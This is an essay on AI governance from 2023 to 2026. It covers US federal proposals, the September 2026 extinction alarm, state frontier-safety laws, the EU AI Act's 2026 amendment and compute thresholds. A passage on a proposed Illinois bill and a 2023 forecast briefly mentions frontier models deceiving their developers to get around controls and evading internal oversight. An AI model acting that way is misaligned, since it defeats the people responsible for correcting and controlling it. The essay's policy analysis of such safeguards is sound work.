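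Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the speed of automated AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office presented another bill as a direct response to the statement. The bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves.

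Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. He said company leaders feared this could happen by the end of the decade, according to IBTimes UK's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Quits* (2026). The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with much of what Coxon had said. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to keep a superintelligent system under control.

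Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, joined in on 12 September with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, and that every frontier developer should behave as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each endorsed the idea in public. Altman then explained that under pacing, progress would stay rapid but be slower than it could be. On 16 September, the French news site Yaktu reported in *Les géants de l’IA veulent créer leur propre organe de supervision* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were planning a joint body to assess the risks of advanced models, inspired by the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

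News coverage of AI jumped. AI warnings were the top story on the main American evening newscasts on 14 September, according to Bonilla (2026) in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*. Bonilla writes for a conservative media watchdog and thought much of the coverage hysterical, so he had no reason to make it look good. Coverage also became more fearful over the same months. The media analysis firm CARMA reviewed 3,481 articles and found that fear passed excitement for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, by 38% to 32%, according to Doglu (2026) in *AI Reputation in Media*.

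The pressure on Washington came from insiders, journalists and politicians, not from large protests. The largest AI safety protest that SmarterArticles knew of had drawn about three hundred people in London in February.

Trump resisted it at first. On 11 September he said he had no concerns about extinction, only about losing to China, and within days he was calling fears of extinction a hoax and a "SICK conspiracy". Vance told AI companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop rather than ask the government for regulation. David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, likewise said that the companies set the pace themselves and needed nobody's permission to slow down, and he suspected them of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, an AI policy newsletter).

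That argument has some merit, since each company could have slowed down alone. But a company that did so might have fallen behind the others, which is the usual reason for a rule that binds everyone.

In Congress, the alarm added to existing proposals. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. By 15 September, Hawley and Blumenthal, who had published their licensing outline almost exactly three years earlier, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). John Kennedy, a Republican senator, was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill.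 But senators said none of these measures was moving, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### An accord, a task force and three proposals

On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's resignation, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary agreement called the Accord on Super Intelligence. Franzen describes it as relying on external audits, board oversight, and safeguards run by the companies. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had started the discussions and circulated wording that ended up in the text. The accord created no regulator but left room for later legislation. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", which had little effect beyond the change in terminology.

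On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members included the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it would report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

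His tone softened too, though not steadily. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

By then the administration was doing more than its language suggested. In September Hashim and his co-writers had accused Trump of choosing to do "exactly nothing". On 4 December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They added that a proposed law requiring government approval before models are released would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. If they are right, the United States went from calling the danger a hoax to vetting models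 in under three months, without passing a law to do so.

In the midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats won both the House and the Senate. A month later three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues set out the differences:

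- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check the models. Obernolte, who co-led the July version, had not formally joined it.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking here as well.
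- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test a model even before staff could use it internally. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

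The SAFE draft is also the only one that directly addresses the speed of AI development. CAISI could make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on what goes into building them. It could also require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban research done entirely by machines. Hashim and colleagues think this draft is the strongest of the three, but they see a serious problem with its timing. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

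None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft would have suspended state rules on AI development for three years. All three would therefore leave in place New York's RAISE Act and the new Illinois law, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the proposals' sponsors will probably have to start again under the new Democratic majorities.

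### How long governments took

The gaps between the main events and the actions that came after them have generally shortened.

| What drew attention | What government did next | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | First Senate oversight hearing, 16 May 2023 | 5½ months |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Biden's executive order, 30 October 2023 | 11 months |
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Bletchley summit, 1 November 2023 | 5 months |
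| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act introduced, 23 July 2026 | 1 week |
| Coxon's resignation, 8 September 2026 | White House accord, 29 September 2026 | 3 weeks |
| Coxon's resignation, 8 September 2026 | MONITOR Act and SAFE draft, early December 2026 | Nearly 3 months |

The order of events does not prove that one caused the next. The FRONTIER Act followed quickly because a draft was already written, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. Some government actions also came before the public paid attention. The June 2026 order and House draft came three months before the September alarm, and the EU and China had begun regulating AI before ChatGPT existed.

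American policy moved away from public opinion in 2025. Trump repealed Biden's order even though concern in Pew's polls had stayed level since 2023. This doesn't show that the public wanted to keep the order, which most people had probably never heard of.

The conflict was plainer in September 2026. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September found that 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue, SmarterArticles reported. In another poll, cited by Hashim and colleagues, 60% wanted to slow down for safety even if China got ahead. In the same week, Trump dismissed the danger and argued that the United States had to win. This carried little political risk, at least for a while, because AI ranked only 22nd among voters' most important issues.

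Congress moved more slowly than any president. Senators first questioned Altman about licensing powerful models in May 2023. In early December 2026, after years of hearings and bills, federal law still set no safety rules for the companies that build these models.

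## Does early attention open policy windows that lead to lasting policy?

Although Congress has not acted, three states have passed safety laws for frontier developers since September 2025. These laws derive at least partly from a California bill that failed in 2024, and are the best evidence so far that early attention can lead to lasting policy.

The main argument for starting early is that rules take effect sooner. Illinois will begin requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers in 2028, four years after California's legislature passed a bill that did not become law. If legislators had not started until 2026 and had moved at the same pace, those audits would have begun around 2030.

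Some early decisions are also hard to reverse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the internet as an example. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, although researchers were warning in the 1970s that computer systems were very hard to secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to fix once businesses and the public had moved online.

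The example shows the harm of waiting more clearly than it shows what lawmakers should have done. To write a network security law in 1976, they would have had to anticipate online banking.

### How a window opens, and who could use it in 2023

Kingdon's three streams (problems, proposals and politics) move at different speeds. Officials may suddenly start to treat a condition as a "problem" because a statistic changes, an existing programme is failing, or an accident happens. Proposals take longer to develop, and the ones that last tend to be workable, affordable and consistent with prevailing values. Someone who starts drafting only when the policy window opens may be too late.

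Even a finished proposal may fail. Signé's Brookings Institution report *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026) describes later research that splits the process into two windows. In the first, the agenda window, a problem and a proposal come together. In the second, the decision window, someone has to assemble the votes and get past anyone with a veto. In one recent version of this theory, the first window yields only a commitment to act, and the hard bargaining comes afterwards.

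In 2023 the problem stream moved first, with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the scientists' warnings. Proposals were furthest along in the European Union, which had a two-year-old draft law and finished it within months. American officials had ideas, such as licences, tests before release and reporting above a compute threshold, but Congress had no detailed bill on frontier models. It was also politically easier for leaders to act alone. Biden could sign an order and Sunak could host a summit, whereas a US law needed majorities in both chambers of Congress that nobody had put together. So the United States and Britain mostly produced commitments that year, and Biden's order lasted only until his successor took office.

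The model fits these events well, but it would fit many others too. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) criticizes most scholars for applying it superficially. In hindsight, almost any law can look like the result of three streams meeting. The model's most useful prediction here is that a burst of attention will produce laws where governments already have a proposal ready, and promises elsewhere. What happened in Europe and Washington in 2023 supports this prediction, though the two differ in many other ways.

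### What officials thought before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey that happened to run both before and after public attention to AI jumped. It put the same questions to 524 local elected officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, about six months after ChatGPT came out. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls officials, drew the random samples from counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents.

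The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. The overall rise was statistically significant, but the difference between the parties' increases was not, so the larger increase among Republicans may be due to chance.

Hatz and colleagues found no significant shift in officials' views on any of the fifteen specific policies they asked about, which ranged from data privacy rules to a tax on robots. Each official saw only five of these policies, so the survey could easily have missed a modest shift on any one of them. It was much better at detecting a change on the general question, which everyone answered. The results therefore suggest that a year of publicity made officials readier for the government to act, but they are weaker evidence that officials' views on what it should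 do stayed the same.

The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, but their forecasts of its specific effects between 2025 and 2050, such as those on jobs or surveillance, did not change significantly. Perhaps they had become more pessimistic about AI in general without having a particular harm in mind.

The survey can't show that ChatGPT caused these changes. Hatz and colleagues questioned different people each year, so they couldn't track whether individuals changed their minds, and other events between the two waves could also have affected opinions. Two waves also can't show whether the new support lasted after 2023. Local officials also have little to do with frontier models. In the survey, 57% thought their own government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed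 to make any.

Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for voters in the 2026 midterms. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* asked them which three issues would be most important to voters. Only 6% chose AI and data centers, compared with 93% for the cost of living and 14% for energy. The share was similar among Democratic (7%) and Republican (5%) staffers.

The staffers seem to have judged voters about right, given how low AI ranked in Jain's poll. A staffer who thinks voters care little about AI has little reason to suggest that her boss use scarce House floor time for an AI bill. But the staffers were asked about voters, and may have thought AI was more important than voters did. Eleven AI bills did get through committee that summer.

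### What is left of the first wave

Most of the institutions governments set up in 2023 and 2024 have outlasted Biden's order, though several have changed their name or purpose.

| What the first wave produced | What happened next | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 | Survives, with more emphasis on national security |
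| US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 | Survives, and several bills would give it more to do |
| Summit series, from Bletchley in 2023 | Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025, New Delhi in February 2026 | Survives, but safety is no longer the main subject |
| Companies' voluntary commitments, 2023 and 2024 | Nobody could enforce them | Partly turned into state law |
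| International expert report on AI safety, commissioned at Bletchley | First full edition in January 2025, second in February 2026 | Survives, and California's experts built on it |

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names. The change probably helped the American one survive, since Trump had promised to undo Biden's policies and no act of Congress protected the institute. It kept staff who knew how to test frontier models, and members of Congress who wanted to write stronger rules in 2026 had an existing body to give the work to. The SAFE AI draft would give CAISI far more power than the institute had in 2023.

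The summits have done less well, though they still bring governments together. When the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, they showed how little the Bletchley declaration bound its signatories.

The expert report's influence is easier to trace. Bengio led the 96 experts who wrote it, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Its first full edition described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose useless measures if they act early or be too late if they wait. In California, Bommasani and colleagues started from this dilemma and recommended rules that would produce more evidence, such as requirements to disclose tests and report accidents.

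The voluntary commitments also carried over into a 2025 California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, whose office described it as a way to codify them and hold every developer to them.

### From a vetoed bill to three state laws

Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, had tried something more ambitious the year before. His SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to run safety tests and take other precautions against catastrophic harm, put duties on companies that rented them computing power, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, the bill passed the legislature easily, although Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress opposed it. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that the technology industry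 lobbied hard against it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on better evidence about where the technology was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about AI's threats.

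Newsom had now publicly accepted the problem but rejected the only proposal for addressing it. He asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a group that would work out a better one. An early draft of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, said only that the legislature intended to set safeguards for frontier models, which might include the group's findings (LegiPlex, 2025).

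The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report (Bommasani et al.) in June. It did not endorse any bill, but it recommended that developers publish information about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers, that outsiders evaluate the models, and that somebody collect reports of accidents. It also noted how much had changed since the veto. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

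Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law as building on the group's recommendations. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, and it protects employees who reveal serious dangers. The attorney general can seek fines.

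SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047 would have been. It lacks the "kill switch" and third-party audits of earlier proposals, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes. According to a California Legislature analysis, further cuts late in the process included lowering the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

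New York's legislature had meanwhile passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a rewrite that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Lawmakers still secured a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and a new state office to oversee developers. But they lost a ban on releasing unsafe models and a threshold based on computing costs that would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

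California's SB 53 first helped weaken New York's RAISE Act, then served as a minimum for it to exceed. Hochul could point to SB 53 as an existing law that the industry had accepted, and the final RAISE Act was weaker than the original bill. Assembly member Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, drew the opposite lesson and called SB 53 "merely a first step", because New York's law still went further.

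Illinois went further still with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third law built on the same template. The law applies its strictest duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations. From 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year, may not tie the auditor's pay to the result, and must publish a summary of the findings.

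Auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, according to Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A company with a poor framework could therefore pass its audit and still release a dangerous model.

Little opposition remained by then. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the state House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. TechNet, a trade group, still objected to the audits. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer can't easily avoid all of them.

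### Did the failed bill make the later ones possible?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are strongly linked. The same senator wrote both bills, Governor Newsom decided on both, and the group that connected them was formed because he vetoed SB 1047. The California Legislature credits the group with "sound principles" in the text of SB 53. A bill that died in committee would probably not have had this effect. Because SB 1047 reached Newsom's desk, he had to give reasons for rejecting it and say what he would accept instead.

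Governor Newsom did not apply all of his reasons for vetoing SB 1047 to SB 53. He had criticised SB 1047 for selecting models by their size and cost, yet SB 53 also uses a compute threshold. His real objection may have been to how much SB 1047 required of companies. If so, it helped SB 53 mainly by making a disclosure law look moderate.

The link from California to New York and Illinois is weaker. Both states were considering frontier AI bills with annual audits by June 2025, before SB 53 passed, and SB 1047 was one of several possible inspirations. New York's final wording clearly came from California, but it weakened the law.

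Similar laws might have passed without this history, because models were getting stronger. By 2025 companies were reporting that their systems could soon help people make biological weapons, and most large developers had already published safety frameworks that a legislature could copy. The earlier fight probably saved time, because as evidence of the risks grew, California already had an experienced sponsor, a governor on record as wanting a law, and experts who had settled most of the details.

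If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have had a stronger law a year earlier. The history supports the view that an early failed attempt is better than none, but legislators would also have learned from an early success.

### Would regulation have come by default?

Some people predicted in late 2023 that substantial regulation would come by default. Their main reasons were that people often plan ahead and listen to experts, that AI would improve gradually and visibly, giving everyone time to study its failures, and that most people naturally don't want to be killed by AI. They expected governments to tighten the rules as models improved, so they thought those worried about AI should focus on making the rules good.

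One such prediction was a 60 to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a realistic simulation, for example, or use a second model as a lie detector.

Three years later, the prediction has a mixed record. It relied heavily on Biden's executive order as a sign of future policy, but Trump revoked the order, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. But state rules did get stricter as models improved, and according to Hashim and colleagues, the Trump administration has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

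The closest thing to a requirement on deception is a bill that the Illinois General Assembly debated. It makes developers report any case in which a frontier model deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. Their safety frameworks must also cover the danger of a model evading oversight inside the company. But the bill lets developers choose their own tests, so the reporting rule is not much use if those tests can't detect deception.

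The forecast has eight years left to run and could easily come true, but the words "by default" now look less accurate. SB 53 became law only after an earlier bill was vetoed, a panel of experts weighed in, and a senator kept trying. The federal government moved away from regulation for more than a year while public concern stayed level. Attention made regulation more likely, but people still had to work to pass it, and a single election could undo part of it.

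### The public or the experts?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that public attention had much to do with it, because ordinary voters hardly had a visible role. Scientists and company leaders signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action backed SB 1047 and, after the veto, promised to keep working on AI safety laws (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Academics wrote the report behind SB 53, and companies helped negotiate the results.

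Research on Congress partly supports the sceptic. Signé describes a 2024 study by the political scientist Schiff, who compared discussion of AI on social media with the attention members of Congress gave it. Public attention generally came first, but only discussion of AI's economic side seemed to influence legislators. Discussion of its ethics did not, even though legislators were becoming more interested in ethics themselves. If this also holds for catastrophic risks, the public may get AI onto the agenda without deciding which of its dangers lawmakers address.

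The experts' role fits Kingdon's model, in which policy change always depends mainly on policy entrepreneurs. But these experts may also have needed a public that had heard of AI. Before 2022 they mostly failed. Yudkowsky and others had been warning about advanced AI for years, but no American legislature had come close to passing a frontier safety law. California's legislature passed one less than two years after ChatGPT's release.

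This comparison can't fully separate the effect of public attention from that of better technology, because ChatGPT brought both at once. Newsom and Wiener could try ChatGPT themselves, and might have acted even if voters had never noticed it. But politicians rarely take on a powerful local industry for a cause voters haven't heard of. Broad but mild public support probably made it safer to vote yes, which may be why the Illinois House passed its bill with no votes against.

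The experts determined the content of the laws. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, respondents worried about jobs and the economy as well as national security. The governor's group left jobs and the environmental effects of data centers out of its report because it understood its task to be about frontier models. If voters had determined the content, the first state laws on powerful AI would probably have included much more about jobs.

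## Were the early rules premature?

California, New York and Illinois passed their safety laws after years of argument about what such laws should contain. The European Union and Colorado passed broader laws earlier, and in 2026 both weakened them before most of the duties had taken effect.

The changes to the EU and Colorado laws are weaker evidence than they seem that early attention produces bad rules. The EU mostly changed dates, and the duties it postponed came from a draft written before ChatGPT's release. Colorado replaced its law before applying it. The EU has not changed the rule that has aged worst, a single number in its law.

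### The Collingridge dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, few people depend on it, so a government can redirect it easily, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge's summary of this stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harm is clear, companies have built products around the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive.

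Collingridge thought governments could deal with the dilemma by choosing policies that they could adjust as evidence came in. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes another approach, which is to forecast the futures a technology might bring and ask which rules people living in them would accept. The history of the EU's law shows that this is hard to do for AI.

The dilemma is more serious for some AI rules than for others. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, notes that AI mostly speeds up or changes activities that authorities already oversee. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a program does the sorting, so a legislator who regulates hiring software starts from a familiar harm. A legislator worried about a model escaping its developer's control has much less precedent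 to draw on. Rules for frontier models are therefore probably more likely to come too early than rules for hiring software.

### What would show that a rule came too early?

Legislatures often amend laws, so an amendment alone is weak evidence that a rule was premature. A premature rule fails because of something legislators could not yet know when they wrote it. It might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones, or companies might be unable to comply because nobody knows how to test for what it requires. The best evidence would be a legislature that enforced a rule for a while, found that it did not work, and rewrote it for that reason.

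If the political pressure has changed since the rule passed and the facts have not, the rule may still be bad, but its timing was probably not the problem. A flaw also doesn't show that the rule was premature if legislators would have repeated it three years later.

### The EU wrote its law for a different kind of AI

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal in 2021. It sorted AI systems by how people use them, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses as "unacceptable" and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones and lighter duties on those with limited risk. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applicants and AI that keeps a medical device or a lift safe.

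ChatGPT did not fit this scheme, because a general-purpose model has no single use. The same model can write a poem, screen job applications or help someone break into a computer. The parliament and the member states' governments therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models. All developers of such models have transparency and copyright duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

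The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act is a good example of Collingridge's dilemma. ChatGPT appeared less than two years later, and the draft had no chapter for products like it. But the draft was not yet law, so negotiators could still fix it, and being early and wrong did the EU little harm at that stage.

The amendment of 2026 is more awkward for defenders of early rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. These are its main effects:

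| Part of the AI Act | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, such as hiring software | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Same date, but systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 |
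| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it is sufficient | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Sexual deepfakes made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems for making them, from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Compute threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 operations | Unchanged |

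The amendment also narrowed the high-risk category. An AI component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The AI Act no longer applies directly to industrial machinery, and the Commission must write AI requirements for it by August 2028 under a separate machinery law. Small and medium-sized companies got simpler paperwork.

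In the regulation's preamble, the European Union blames the delay mainly on a lack of preparation. The AI Act sets broad requirements, such as accuracy and robustness, and leaves the technical details to standards bodies. Their standards were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise companies, which made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

The EU's mistake was mostly that it underestimated how long the preparations would take. Legislators set a starting date before the standards existed. This was arguably premature, since it is hard to write a standard for something engineers don't yet know how to measure. But the EU kept the main duties for high-risk systems, which suggests that it still thinks they are the right ones.

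The chapter that the EU added in a hurry after ChatGPT kept to its timetable. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If public excitement had produced the bad rules, one would expect this chapter to have fallen behind schedule. But it may have had an easier start because it applies to far fewer companies and relies less on unfinished standards.

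Enforcement may still fall short. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to take effect, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### How a compute threshold works

To decide which general-purpose models need the stricter duties, the EU relies largely on the amount of calculation used to train them. Engineers count this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb estimates the total:

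training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each about the length of a short word. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) applies this kind of estimate to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Multiplying 6 by the model's 405 billion parameters and by the roughly 15 trillion tokens of text it was trained on gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25. The law therefore presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which triggers the stricter duties.

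Suppose another developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on the same amount of text. Its total is 6.3 × 10^24, about two thirds of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. The Commission can still put such a model in the stricter category for other reasons. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the law's criteria for systemic risk concerns compute.

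Both models would fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 order. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* calls both numbers arbitrary. That is fair, but speed limits are arbitrary too, and a better test is whether the number separates the more dangerous models from the rest.

In 2023, a threshold based on training computation probably identified the most capable models fairly well. Those models had used the most computation to train, and few companies could afford them. A threshold also lets a government act early, because a developer can estimate the total before training starts. This is one reason *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends thresholds despite their faults. A practical weakness, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, is that governments rely on companies' self-reported figures.

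### Why the threshold wears out

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train in the first year would take 10^25 two years later and 5 × 10^24 the year after that. It would then fall below the threshold while being just as dangerous as before.

Meanwhile, companies have more and better chips, so models that are no longer near the frontier pass the threshold too. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. A fixed threshold can therefore cover some models it shouldn't and miss others it should cover. Raising it to 10^26, as some experts recommend, would exempt the mediocre models but miss more of the small, efficient ones.

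Developers can also make a model more capable after training by using more computation when it runs. The model might reason at length before answering, or try a problem hundreds of times and keep the best result. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. With 10,000 times as much computation at run time, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold.

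When that paper appeared, many of these techniques stopped helping beyond a certain point, which limited the problem. The extra computation also costs money each time someone uses the model, but a person who wants an answer to a single dangerous question may be willing to pay.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU's and Biden's thresholds and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and found that none of them addressed the computation models use at run time. Developers can also stay below a training threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model or by reusing parts of one. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but not as a complete system of regulation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests adding a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning.

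Of all the early rules, the 2023 compute threshold best fits the definition of a premature rule. It was based on the view that training was the main source of a model's abilities, which became less true soon afterwards. But states have continued to use compute thresholds in newer laws, including California's narrower SB 53, so waiting a year or two would probably not have produced a better trigger.

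### Colorado replaced its law before trying it

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024 despite what he called "reservations". It covered AI used for important decisions about jobs, housing, education and health care. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) summarises the main duties. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The companies using the systems also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's likely effects, and the law required reports to the state's attorney general.

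The law was supposed to take effect in February 2026. Legislators tried to amend it in their regular 2025 session and again in a special session that summer, but could agree only to delay it until 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, and the federal Justice Department filed its own complaint on 24 April. The department argued that the law forced companies to speak against their will and to take account of race and sex, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, which links the complaint to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer.

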